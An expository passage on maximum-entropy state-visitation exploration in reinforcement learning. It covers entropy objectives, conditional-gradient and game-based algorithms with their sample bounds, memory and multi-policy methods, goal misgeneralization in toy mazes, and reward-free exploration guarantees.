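# Maximum-entropy state visitation as unsupervised exploration in reinforcement learning

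## What does it mean to explore without a reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in an environment, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number that the designers attach to states or actions, such as a point for finding the exit of a maze. Maximum-entropy state visitation is an objective for an agent that has no reward to pursue. The agent learns instead to divide its time as evenly as it can among the states of its environment. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) posed the problem in the form later work builds on and gave an algorithm that provably comes close to the best achievable evenness.

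### States, policies and visits

The usual mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a mouse in a maze, a state could be the positions of the mouse and the cheese, and the actions could be steps in four directions. Removing the reward function leaves a reward-free Markov decision process, in which the agent can still move around.

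A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy and the environment together determine the share of time the agent spends in each state. These shares form the state-visitation distribution d(s), which can be defined in more than one way depending on how time is counted.

In the discounted version, early steps count for more than late ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, Lee, Sun and Abbeel (2025), in *SEMDICE*, write it as

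d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s), with t running from 0 to infinity.

If a run stopped after each step with probability 1 − γ, d(s) would be the probability that it stopped in state s. The discount sets a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is ten steps when γ = 0.9. At that discount, a state that the agent cannot reach before step 50 can hold at most 0.9⁵⁰, about half a percent, of the distribution. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026) object to discounting for this reason, since an exploring agent ought to visit distant states too. They instead use the long-run average share of time spent in each state.

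The episodic version suits environments that restart after a fixed number of steps H. If d_h(s) is the probability of being in state s at step h, then the share of the whole episode spent in s is the average

d(s) = (1/H) Σₕ d_h(s), with h running from 1 to H.

### Measuring evenness

Shannon entropy turns the evenness of a distribution into a single number:

H(d) = − Σₛ d(s) log d(s).

The entropy is the average of −log d(s) over the agent's visits, where d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s. Rarely visited states have a large −log d(s). The entropy is zero when the agent never leaves one state, and with n states it reaches its maximum, log n, when the agent spends equal time in each.

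In an environment with four states, one policy spends 70% of its time in one state and 10% in each of the others. With natural logarithms, the first state contributes 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.250 to the entropy and each of the others contributes 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230, for a total of 0.94. A policy that spends 25% of its time in each state has entropy log 4, or 1.39. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of states, which is about 2.6 for the uneven policy and exactly 4 for the even one.

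In this report, state entropy always means the entropy of d(s), the share of time spent in state s over the whole run or episode. Some papers use similar names for related quantities. Adamczyk and colleagues even out visits to state-action pairs. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) also uses state-action pairs, but computes a separate entropy for each step of the episode and adds them up. The choice of quantity can reverse the ranking of two policies, as the next example shows.

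### Random actions do not give even visits

The phrase "maximum entropy" already had another meaning in reinforcement learning. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced in a paper of that name, maximizes the expected sum of

r(s, a) + α H(π(· | s)).

The second term is the action entropy, which is the entropy of the policy's choice among actions in the agent's current state. The coefficient α sets its weight relative to the reward. Haarnoja and colleagues describe the aim as succeeding at the task "while acting as randomly as possible", and they intended the term to help the agent learn a task, not to replace the task. If the reward is zero everywhere, only the entropy term remains, and the best policy is a random walk that picks every action with equal probability in every state.

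In a small example, an agent moves along a line of eleven cells numbered from −5 to 5. It starts at 0 and makes five moves, so an episode contains six visits. One policy flips a fair coin before every move to choose left or right. Another flips the coin only at 0 and then keeps moving outward. The two policies divide their time among the cells as follows.

| Cell | Coin flip at every cell | Coin flip at 0 only |
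|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3% | 16.7% |
| 1 and −1, each | 19.8% | 8.3% |
| 2 and −2, each | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 3 and −3, each | 4.7% | 8.3% |
| 4 and −4, each | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| 5 and −5, each | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| State entropy | 1.86 | 2.37 |

The random walk has the highest possible action entropy, yet it visits the centre sixty times as often as either end. The outward policy acts at random only at 0, but it has the highest state entropy that any policy can achieve here. Every episode must begin at 0, so no policy can reach the maximum of log 11 (about 2.40), but the outward policy divides the remaining time equally among the other ten cells. Some randomness is still necessary, because an agent that always turned right at 0 would never visit the left half.

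Adding up the position entropies of the separate steps instead reverses the order. The random walk gets 5.92 and the outward policy 3.47, because the outward agent can be in only two places at any given step. Both quantities are valid measures of unpredictability, but only the entropy of the pooled distribution measures how evenly the agent covers the line during an episode.

On a line with walls, where a bump leaves the agent in place, a random walk visits every cell equally often in the long run, but this takes many moves. The expected number of moves before the walk first reaches either end is the product of the starting distances to the two ends. From the centre of the small line, that is 25 moves. If each end is 100 cells away, it is 10,000, while walking steadily in one direction would take 100. Random walks are far slower in some other environments. *A Survey of Exploration Methods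 in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the time random-walk exploration takes grows exponentially with the size of the environment. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) gives an example with a treasure chest at the end of a long run of correct moves, where an agent that relies on random deviations needs a learning time on the order of 2ᴺ for a problem of size N.

Maximizing action entropy can also fail to maximize state entropy within a single step. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) gives an example with three actions, two of which lead to the same next state. If the agent chooses evenly among the actions, it reaches that state two-thirds of the time. To reach both next states equally often, it has to choose the third action half the time. In the grid-world experiments in *Marginalized State Distribution Entropy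 Regularization in Policy Optimization* (2019), policies trained for state entropy reached more of the grid than policies trained for action entropy.

### Why explore before there is a task

The practical reason to explore without a reward is that the same experience can serve many tasks. An agent trained on one reward learns what that reward requires and typically starts over when the task changes. An agent that explores widely first produces a set of recorded transitions, from which an algorithm can later compute behaviour for a new reward, and a policy from which further training can start. Lee and colleagues compare this unsupervised pretraining to the way language and vision models learn from large unlabelled datasets before being adapted to a particular use. Their intuition is that an agent that already goes everywhere will find even a very sparse reward fairly soon.

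Lee and colleagues also give a worst-case argument for even visitation, which they take from earlier work by Eysenbach and others. Suppose a later task may require the agent to spend all its time in some one state, and suppose the difficulty of adapting is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another) between the required distribution and the pretrained one. For a target state s this divergence is −log d(s), so the worst case is the least-visited state. In the four-state example, the worst-case divergence is −log 0.1 = 2.30 for the uneven policy and 1.39 for the even policy, which is the lowest any distribution can achieve.

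The argument depends on its assumption about tasks. In most environments, an agent has to pass through some states to reach others and cannot stay wherever it likes. Under these constraints, the most even distribution of visits may not be the best preparation for the worst-case task. The argument therefore supports evenness as a sensible default when nothing is known about the task, but it does not provide a guarantee for every possible reward. Research on reward-free exploration provides that guarantee using other methods.

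### Other rewards an agent can give itself

An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own experience. State entropy can be expressed as an intrinsic reward. If d is the distribution of states the agent visits, and the agent receives −log d(s) for each visit to s, then its average reward is the entropy of d. However, d depends on the policy, so the reward for each state changes as the policy changes.

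Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the main alternatives with their formulas:

- Visit counts. The agent receives 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times it has visited s so far in training.
- Prediction error. The agent learns a model that predicts the next state from the present state and action, and receives the squared error of the prediction. It therefore heads for places where its model is poor.
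- Learned skills. The agent follows one of several behaviours, labelled z, while a second network guesses the label from the states it visits. The reward is log q(z | s) − log p(z), where q is the network's guess and p the prior probability of the label. It is high when the state gives the skill away.

Visit counts are the measure most closely related to state entropy, but they cover the whole history of training, whereas state entropy describes a single policy. An agent could spend Monday in the left half of a building and Tuesday in the right half, and its counts would be even although it never had a policy that covered both. Lee and colleagues saw something like this in random environments with 20 states and 4 actions. A baseline that rewarded visits to states rare in the accumulated data brought the entropy of that data close to its maximum, but the state entropy of its policy fell short.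 Which entropy matters depends on whether the data or the policy will be kept.

Skill learning is further from maximizing state entropy, because two skills can be perfectly distinguishable while both ignore most of the environment. When Kayal and colleagues compared intrinsic rewards on MiniGrid, a set of small grid-world puzzles, rewarding agents based on visit counts led to the best exploration when they received a compact description of the grid, but worked much less well when they received images. Skill learning did not help exploration in these puzzles. The agents also had a task reward, though the skill learners received it only after a pretraining phase, so the comparison is weaker evidence about exploration without a task reward.

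### Goals, proxies and the states that separate them

Broad exploration could also matter for a reason other than efficiency. Suppose the cheese was in the top-left corner of nearly every maze the mouse trained on. The mouse's designers want it to go to the cheese, but a mouse that has learned to go to the corner earns almost the same reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses this example. "Go to the cheese" is the intended goal, and "go to the corner" is a proxy goal, meaning one that fits the training experience about as well as the intended goal but differs from it elsewhere.

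The disagreement states are those in which the two goals give different rewards or call for different behaviour. When the cheese is in the corner, there are no such states. When it is elsewhere, they include the empty corner and any junction where the routes to the corner and the cheese diverge. At earlier junctions, the same turn is best for both goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify whole mazes instead of single states. They count a maze as failing to distinguish the goals if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so training in such a maze can never penalise a policy that is optimal for the proxy.

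When the separating mazes are rare, training barely penalizes the wrong goal. If they make up 1% of the training mazes and returns lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. The mouse can learn the wrong goal even if the designers made no mistake in the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues use that term only when a system competently pursues an unintended goal despite correct feedback during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a well-known instance, in which an agent in the video game CoinRun learned to move right instead of to the coin.

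An agent that spreads its visits evenly across states seems like a natural remedy, because it should reach the rare states as well as the common ones. Whether it does depends on the answers to two questions.

One question is how close these methods come to guaranteed coverage, meaning that the agent visits every state that some policy could reach, and visits it often enough given how hard it is to reach. A policy can have high entropy and still miss a state. In the four-state environment, a policy that splits its time equally among three states and never enters the fourth has an entropy of log 3, or 1.10, which is higher than the 0.94 of the uneven policy that visits all four.

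Exploration may also fail to reach the disagreement states. If nothing a mouse does can move the cheese from the corner of a maze, the mouse can visit every cell and still never see the cheese anywhere else.

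## How does an agent find the policy that spreads its visits most evenly?

Because the entropy reward −log d(s) changes with the policy, an agent that just maximizes the current reward can alternate between policies forever. After it has gone right for a while, states on the left are rarely visited and give a high reward, so it switches to the left, which makes states on the right rare. The algorithms in this section avoid this cycle, most of them by averaging over policies, though not every way of averaging works.

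### Two ways to average policies

A function is concave if its value at the average of two points is never less than the average of its values at those points. Any local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so an algorithm that keeps increasing the function's value cannot get stuck at a lower one. Entropy is a concave function of the distribution d, but Hazan and colleagues used an environment with six states and two actions to prove that it is not a concave function of the policy π(a | s).

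For example, suppose an agent starts at the top of a small pyramid and moves down twice, going left or right each time. It ends in one of three bottom states and stays there, so with a discount factor close to 1, it spends almost all its time in the bottom row. It can reach the middle bottom state by going left then right, or right then left.

- Policy A goes left at the top with probability 2/3. From the left-hand state it picks the left or middle bottom state with equal probability. From the right-hand state it always goes to the right bottom state.
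- Policy B is the mirror image of policy A.

Both policies reach each bottom state a third of the time, which gives an entropy of log 3, or 1.099. Averaging their action probabilities in every state gives a new policy that goes left at the top half the time and moves outward from either second-row state with probability 3/4. It reaches the three bottom states with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, so its entropy is 1.082. The average of two perfect policies is worse than either of them because the chance of reaching a state is a product of successive action probabilities, and multiplying the averaged probabilities does not generally give the average of the original products.

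The other way to average is to toss a coin at the start of each episode and follow either A or B until the end. The state distribution is then exactly the average of A's and B's distributions, so it is still even. This is called a mixture policy, and if it uses policy πᵢ with probability αᵢ, its distribution is Σᵢ αᵢ d_πᵢ(s).

It follows that the set of achievable distributions is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. Written for state-action pairs, with d₀ as the distribution over starting states, the set consists of all non-negative d(s, a) that satisfy

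Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) d₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′) for every state s,

where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). The equation says that the time spent in a state has to match the flow into it. In a small environment with known transition probabilities, a standard convex solver can maximize the entropy over this set directly. For a game with more states than any computer can list, or an environment whose transitions nobody knows, Hazan and colleagues needed something else.

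### The conditional-gradient algorithm

An agent can search for this policy with the conditional-gradient method, also called the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. The method approximates the function near the current point with a linear one, finds the point in the convex set that maximizes the approximation, and moves part of the way towards it. This suits reinforcement learning because maximizing a linear function of the state-visitation distribution d is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Such a function has the form Σₛ d(s) r(s), which is a policy's average reward when the reward in state s is r(s).

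Starting from any policy, each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate the distribution d of the current mixture, for instance by running it and counting visits.
2. Use the gradient of the entropy as the reward. The gradient is −log d(s) − 1, and the −1 can be dropped because it affects all policies equally.
3. Plan for this reward, which produces a new policy.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with a small weight η, and multiply the existing weights by 1 − η.

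Two rounds are easy to do by hand on a line of five cells numbered −2 to 2. The agent starts at 0 and makes two moves, so each episode has three visits. The initial policy moves left or right with equal probability, and for simplicity each new policy gets a weight of 1/2.

| Cell | Initial share | Reward in round 1 | Share after round 1 | Reward in round 2 | Share after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
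| −2 | 8.3% | 2.48 | 4.2% | 3.18 | 18.8% |
| −1 | 16.7% | 1.79 | 8.3% | 2.48 | 20.8% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.69 | 41.7% | 0.88 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 1.79 | 25.0% | 1.39 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 2.48 | 20.8% | 1.57 | 10.4% |
| State entropy | 1.36 | | 1.38 | | 1.50 |

In round 1, going straight to either end earns 0.69 + 1.79 + 2.48 = 4.97, more than any other route. Suppose the planner breaks the tie by going right. Half the episodes now go right, which lowers the rewards there. In round 2, going left earns 6.54 and going right earns 3.83, so the planner adds a policy that always goes left. Neither new policy explores well by itself, since each ignores half the line, but the mixture spreads its visits evenly.

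The planner chooses right again in round 3. A weight of 1/2 would shift the mixture too far toward right and lower its entropy from 1.504 to 1.495. With a weight of 1/5, the entropy rises to 1.534. The maximum is 1.561, which an agent achieves by going left in half its episodes and right in the other half.

### How many rounds it takes

The proof that the algorithm works bounds the gap between the best achievable entropy and the entropy of the current mixture. For the current reward, the planner's policy is at least as good as the maximum-entropy policy, apart from planning error. Concavity then implies that each round multiplies the gap by at most 1 − η and adds some error. Some of this error comes from imperfect planning and estimation. The rest comes from the curvature of the objective and has size η²β, where β measures how fast the gradient can change.

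Entropy itself causes a difficulty at this point. Had the line example started with a policy that always goes right, the left cells would have had d(s) = 0 and an infinite reward. Hazan and colleagues therefore optimize a smoothed entropy,

H_σ(d) = − Σₛ d(s) log(d(s) + σ),

which differs from the true entropy by at most nσ when there are n states. An unvisited state now pays −log σ, which is finite. The price is a curvature of up to 2/σ, so σ can't be too small. With σ = ε/(20n), they prove that the mixture comes within ε of the maximum entropy after

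T ≥ (400 n/ε²) log(10 log n/ε)

rounds. For the five-cell line and ε = 0.1, this is about a million rounds, each adding a policy with a weight of five in a million. Three rounds by hand came within 0.03 of the maximum, so the bound is a worst-case guarantee and a poor forecast of the work needed in an easy case. The factor n comes only from the smoothing. For an objective that is smooth to begin with, the number of rounds does not depend on the number of states.

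In an unknown environment, the planner also has to learn where actions lead. Hazan and colleagues adapt an older method that calls a state "known" once the agent has tried every action there often enough. The planner pretends that unknown states pay the maximum reward. The policy it finds is then either nearly optimal or quick to enter an unknown state, and the latter can happen only a limited number of times. Transitions recorded in one round remain valid in the next, since only the reward has changed. Ignoring logarithms, the total for A actions is on the order of

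n²A/(ε³(1 − γ)²) + n³/ε⁶

episodes. The second term is the cost of estimating the mixture's distribution again in every round.

### The first experiments

Hazan and colleagues tried the algorithm on three simulated control problems and compared it with an agent that acts at random. For MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, they divided the two-dimensional state space into a 10 × 9 grid. For Pendulum they used an 8 × 8 grid. For Ant, a four-legged robot with a 29-dimensional state, they kept the two position coordinates and compressed the other 27 into five random combinations, which left seven dimensions. The planner still used the full state. In all three problems the entropy of the mixture grew over the rounds, and as the mixture gained policies, the ant visited more distinct positions in the same amount of time.

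The agents in these experiments trained on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to d, rather than on entropy. Minimizing this divergence is the same as maximizing the uniform cross-entropy objective, the average over all states of log d(s). The gradient of this objective is proportional to 1/d(s), so halving a state's share of visits doubles its reward, whereas the entropy reward −log d(s) increases by only 0.69. Hazan and colleagues remark that this objective may push harder for uniform coverage. The experiments therefore support the general recipe of estimating, planning and mixing, but they do not directly test entropy as the objective.

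The Ant experiment also shows where counting stops working. With 16 bins for each position coordinate and 15 for each of the other five dimensions, the grid has about 194 million cells. Hazan and colleagues estimated the distribution from 100,000 steps per round, so at least 99.9% of the cells would have a count of zero under any policy. Later deep-learning methods replace the counts with distances between nearby states.

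### Fewer samples through a prediction game

Later theoretical work reduced the number of episodes needed. Tiapkin and colleagues compare their own two algorithms, EntGame and RegEntGame, with three earlier ones: the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues, which they call MaxEnt; Cheung's TOC-UCRL2 from 2019; and Zahavy and colleagues' MetaEnt from 2021. They convert all the bounds to episodes of H steps in an environment with S states and A actions, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The last column evaluates each bound at S = 10, A = 2, H = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1, ignoring the constants and logarithms that the bounds leave out.

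| Algorithm | Order of the number of episodes | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt (2018) | H⁴S²A/ε³ + S³/ε⁶ | 3 × 10⁹ |
| TOC-UCRL2 (2019) | H⁴S²A/ε² + H³S/ε³ | 2.1 × 10⁸ |
| MetaEnt (2021) | H⁴S²A/(δ²ε²) + H³S/ε³ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| EntGame (2023) | H⁴S²A/ε² + HSA/ε | 2 × 10⁸ |
| RegEntGame (2023) | H²SA/ε² + H⁸S⁴A/ε | 2 × 10¹³ |

EntGame is named after a game between two players. A forecaster announces a distribution d̄ over state-action pairs, and a sampler chooses a policy whose distribution over those pairs is d. The sampler receives log(1/d̄) for each pair it visits, so it earns more for pairs that the forecaster considered less likely. If the forecaster knew d, its best forecast would be d, and the sampler's average payoff would be the entropy of d. The sampler's best strategy is therefore the maximum-entropy policy.

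The algorithm plays the game repeatedly. The forecaster predicts from the counts of past visits, after adding one imaginary visit to each state-action pair. The sampler plans the route with the highest total reward, including a bonus for poorly known transitions, and follows it for one episode. In the five-cell line, suppose we ignore the actions and pool the steps of the episode. After two trips to the right, the adjusted counts from left to right are 1, 1, 3, 3 and 3, for a total of 11. The reward is log(11/1) = 2.40 in each of the two left cells and log(11/3) = 1.30 in each of the other three, so the sampler goes left. The imaginary visits keep the rewards finite, as Hazan's smoothing does.

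EntGame needs fewer samples than MaxEnt because it needs just one episode per round. MaxEnt has to estimate the whole distribution of its mixture accurately before it can set the next reward. EntGame outputs an equal mixture of all the policies it has played, so it needs only the average of their distributions, which the accumulated counts already estimate.

RegEntGame first explores to learn the transitions and then gives the sampler an extra reward for random actions. This reward makes the planning problem smooth, so the error in the final result scales with the square of the error in the estimated values. Estimating those values to an accuracy of about √ε is therefore enough for accuracy ε in the result. The leading term in the number of episodes, H²SA/ε², grows in proportion to S, whereas any method that prepares for every possible reward needs a number that grows with S². Maximizing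 entropy is thus statistically easier than preparing for every reward, which suggests that it also achieves less.

The last column of the table shows that a "faster" algorithm can have a larger bound unless ε is very small. In the small example, RegEntGame has by far the largest bound because of its second term, and its bound becomes smaller than EntGame's only when ε falls below about one millionth. EntGame's bound is barely smaller than TOC-UCRL2's at ε = 0.1, but about six times smaller at ε = 0.001. These are all upper bounds, and Tiapkin and colleagues point out that no matching lower bound is known. They conjecture that a rate proportional to 1/ε is possible.

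The bounds for EntGame and RegEntGame also apply to the sum of the entropies at the separate steps. Tiapkin and colleagues pooled the counts across steps in their experiment on a chain of 31 states, which changes the objective to the entropy of the pooled distribution. The exact maximum-entropy policy for that chain spread its visits most evenly of the policies they compared.

### An eigenvector method without rollouts

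All the algorithms so far run their policies in the environment to find out which states those policies visit. In *A Value-Based Approach to Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026) instead calculate the policy from the transition probabilities. Their method, EVE (eigenvector-based exploration), maximizes the entropy of the long-run distribution over state-action pairs.

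EVE begins with a reference policy π₀ and adds a penalty for departing from it. The strength of the penalty is 1/β. For a fixed reward r, earlier work had solved this penalized problem with the matrix

P̃(s′, a′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) π₀(a′ | s′) exp(β r(s, a)).

The matrix's largest eigenvalue has one left eigenvector u and one right eigenvector v. The best policy is proportional to π₀(a | s) u(s, a), and the share of time it spends on each state-action pair is u(s, a) v(s, a).

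For exploration, the reward should be minus the logarithm of the visits, or −log(uv). But u and v themselves depend on the reward. Adamczyk and colleagues put this reward into the eigenvector equations and eliminate v, which leaves a single equation to iterate. With β = 1 and q = log u, it is

q(s, a) = ½ log E[exp q(s′, a′)] − ½ log Σ P(s, a | s̄, ā) exp(−q(s̄, ā)).

The first term is high when the pair (s, a) leads to valuable pairs. The second depends on the pairs (s̄, ā) that can come just before it. If many pairs lead to (s, a), the agent will pass through it anyway, so the value of (s, a) goes down. An outer loop then makes the resulting policy the new reference policy and repeats the process. Once the new policy matches the reference, the penalty is zero and only the entropy remains.

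Adamczyk and colleagues prove that a version of the update that looks m steps ahead converges to a solution that is unique up to scale, where m is large enough for every state-action pair to reach every other in exactly m steps. Their preprint had claimed convergence for the one-step update as well. They also prove that the outer loop never lowers the entropy, which is weaker than proving that the entropy reaches its maximum.

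Adamczyk and colleagues tested EVE in a small grid world with a cliff that sends the agent back to the start. Over five random initializations, EVE reached higher entropy in fewer updates than the MaxEnt algorithm and several methods that recompute the reward −log d after each change of policy. The methods that recompute the reward oscillated, so Adamczyk and colleagues had to blend successive rewards to steady them. EVE also stores only one policy, while MaxEnt stores every policy in its mixture.

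EVE can avoid rollouts only if the transitions are already known, both forwards and backwards. In an unknown environment, the agent would first have to explore to learn them. If the transitions are known and the environment is small, the problem is already a convex program, so other methods can find the same answer, though more slowly. The theory covers only deterministic environments. An extension to random transitions exists but requires another loop, and EVE has not yet been tested with images or continuous states.

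### Does the agent need a memory?

An agent following a mixture policy has to remember which policy it drew at the start of the episode, but a memoryless policy can produce the same state-visitation distribution. If a policy has discounted state-action distribution d(s, a), the memoryless policy that chooses action a in state s with probability d(s, a)/d(s) has the same distribution. On the five-cell line, the mixture of "always left" and "always right" becomes "flip a coin at 0, then keep going outward". Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, show that the same is true of the distribution averaged over a finite episode if the memoryless policy may also depend on the time step.

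But d is an average over infinitely many episodes. If an agent gets only one episode, how evenly it spreads its visits within that episode may matter. Mutti and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough time to visit both. Suppose each room is a single cell and an episode consists of five visits, with the agent returning to the centre after each trip. An agent with a memory visits one side and then the other, so the centre gets 60% of its visits and each side gets 20%. A memoryless agent picks a side at random, with equal probability, each time it is at the centre. In half of its episodes, it visits the same side twice and misses the other.

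Averaged over many episodes, both agents have the same state distribution, with an entropy of 0.95. The average entropy within a single episode is 0.95 for the agent with memory and 0.81 for the agent without it. An agent's average within-episode entropy can never exceed the entropy of its averaged distribution, because entropy is concave.

A clock would be enough in this example, because the agent could always go left on its first move and right on its third. If trips took a random amount of time, the agent could no longer tell from the clock which side it had visited. Mutti and colleagues prove that in every environment, some deterministic policy that uses the full history achieves the highest possible average entropy within an episode. Memoryless policies do strictly worse whenever the best of them has to choose at random. In tests on two three-state environments, the best policy with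 memory outperformed the best memoryless one both times.

Finding the best policy with a memory is hard, though. One approach is to treat each possible history as a separate state, but with S states and T steps per episode, the number of histories can grow as Sᵀ. Ten states and twenty steps can give 10²⁰ histories. Mutti and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. They suggest several compromises, such as remembering only the last few states or using a recurrent neural network to update a summary of the history at each step. Remembering two states is enough for one of their test environments. In the other, a river with a current that pushes the agent back, any window shorter than the whole episode performs somewhat worse.

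*Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations* (Jain, Lehnert and colleagues, 2023) presents a learning algorithm that summarizes the agent's history. The agent keeps two vectors with one entry per state. The predecessor vector η records the share of the episode already spent in each state. The successor vector ψ predicts the share that the rest of the episode will add if the agent takes a given action now. Their sum, η + ψ, predicts the share of the whole episode spent in each state, and the agent takes the action that gives this prediction the highest entropy.

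In the five-visit example, suppose the agent has gone left and returned to the centre. If it now goes right, the forecast is 60% centre, 20% left and 20% right, with an entropy of 0.95. If it goes left again, the forecast is 60% centre and 40% left, with an entropy of 0.67, so the agent goes right. The past part of the forecast only requires a record of the visits so far. A recurrent network learns the future part from experience.

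Jain and colleagues compared their agent with MaxEnt on two short chains and three grid worlds. Its state visits within a single episode had 20–50% higher entropy. In the grids with two and four rooms, it visited every state, while MaxEnt visited about 50–60% of them. On two tasks with simulated robot arms, it covered close to 90% of the area the fingertip could reach, while MaxEnt covered roughly 50% on one and 40% on the other. MaxEnt was not designed to do well in a single episode, so the comparison mostly measures how much memory helps within one episode.

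The method learns an approximation with no guarantee for environments in general, so the hardness result still applies. In the four-room grid, the agent missed a spot and had to return to it later. When transitions are random, the forecast averages over possible futures, so its entropy can be higher than that of any actual episode.

### Many agents at once

If several copies of the environment can run side by side, one agent can take the left room while another takes the right. Neither needs a memory. De Paola, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *K-Myriad*, train a whole population of policies this way. Their objective is the entropy of the average distribution

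d(s) = (1/m) Σᵢ d_πᵢ(s), with i running from 1 to m.

K-Myriad trains m policies together to maximize the entropy of the state distribution of their equal mixture. The conditional-gradient algorithm instead adds policies to a mixture one at a time and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. In K-Myriad, the policies share the first layers of one neural network, and each has its own small output network. K-Myriad estimates the entropy from the distances between nearby states in the policies' pooled data. A policy that visits places where another policy has already been adds little to this entropy, so the policies learn to visit different places.

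De Paola and colleagues ran 1,000 copies of a simulated ant controlled by 1, 10 or 50 policies, keeping the total number of episodes fixed. On open ground, the single policy reached the highest entropy, since it learned from all the data while each of the 50 policies learned from a fiftieth of it. But on terrain with stairs or caves, the 50 policies together reached higher entropy with fewer samples.

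They then gave the ants a task with a reward only near a goal. They tried all 50 policies, picked the one that succeeded most often and trained it further. It learned faster than a policy pretrained alone, but the two performed about equally well by the end of training. Both did much better than a randomly initialized policy. Choosing the best of 50 requires trial episodes with the task reward. It also discards the other 49 policies, and so loses the even coverage that the population achieved only as a group.

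## What would count as provable coverage?

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise test of whether exploration has produced good enough data for later tasks. After exploring without a reward, the agent must be able to compute a near-optimal policy for any reward it then receives, without collecting more data. Jin and colleagues point out that designers often revise a reward many times before the agent behaves as they want.

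### Two phases

In the exploration phase, the agent runs K episodes of H steps each. It chooses a policy before each episode and records the states it visits and the actions it takes. In the planning phase, it can no longer access the environment. It receives a reward function that gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and must use the recorded data to compute a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best achievable. An adversary who has seen the data may choose any number of reward functions, and with high probability the agent must succeed for all of them. Algorithms are compared by the number of episodes K they need, and fewer is better.

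### States that are almost out of reach

Requiring a fixed number of visits to every state would be too strict. Jin and colleagues give an example with five states, in which no policy can reach one state and the best policy for reaching another succeeds once in a million episodes. A hundred visits to that state would take about a hundred million episodes.

They therefore measure each state's reachability,

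λₕ(s) = max over π of P(sₕ = s | π),

which is the highest probability with which any policy can be in state s at step h. A state is δ-significant at step h if λₕ(s) is at least δ. The agent may ignore all the others.

Ignoring insignificant states is safe because the reward at each step is at most 1, so an agent that has no data on a state can misjudge the reward from the rest of the episode by at most H. At any one step, a policy is in an insignificant state with probability at most Sδ, where S is the number of states. Over H steps, the total error is therefore at most SH²δ. Jin and colleagues set δ = ε/(2SH²), which limits the error to ε/2. With ten states, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the threshold δ is one episode in 20,000.

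### Learning to reach each state

The exploration algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose a state s and a step h. Set the reward to 1 for being in s at step h and to 0 otherwise. A policy's expected reward is then its probability of being in s at that step, so the best policy achieves λₕ(s).
2. Run an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on this reward for N₀ episodes and keep all the policies it used. Change each of them so that it picks a random action when it is in s at step h.
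3. Do the same for every other combination of state and step.
4. Draw a policy at random from the whole collection, run it for one episode and record what happens. Repeat this N times.

For step 2, Jin and colleagues use the EULER algorithm, whose error is smaller when the best achievable reward is smaller. This helps with states that are significant but hard to reach. If N₀ is on the order of S²AH⁴/δ, where A is the number of actions, the policies trained for a significant state reach it on average at least half as often as the best policy does.

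Let μₕ(s, a) be the probability that an episode in step 4 takes action a in state s at step h. Jin and colleagues prove that, for every policy π and every significant state,

P(sₕ = s, aₕ = a | π) ≤ 2SAH · μₕ(s, a).

In the factor 2SAH, the 2 allows for imperfect training, the A for the random choice of action, and the SH for the chance of drawing a policy trained for that state and step. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, 2SAH is 400. If the best policy is in a given state at step 5 in 80% of episodes, the data will include each action there in at least 0.2% of episodes on average. If the best policy gets there in only 1% of episodes, the minimum is 0.0025%, so coverage in this sense does not require visiting all states equally often.

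### Why this is enough for any reward

The planner estimates the transition probabilities from the recorded counts and computes the best policy as if the estimates were exact. This works if the estimated model predicts the value of every policy accurately, for every reward. The prediction error for a policy π is at most the sum over all steps of

E_π | Σ (P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) − Pₕ(s′ | s, a)) V̂(s′) |,

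where P̂ is the estimated probability, the inner sum runs over next states s′, and V̂(s′) is the reward the model predicts from s′ onwards. An error in the model therefore matters only in proportion to how often π encounters it.

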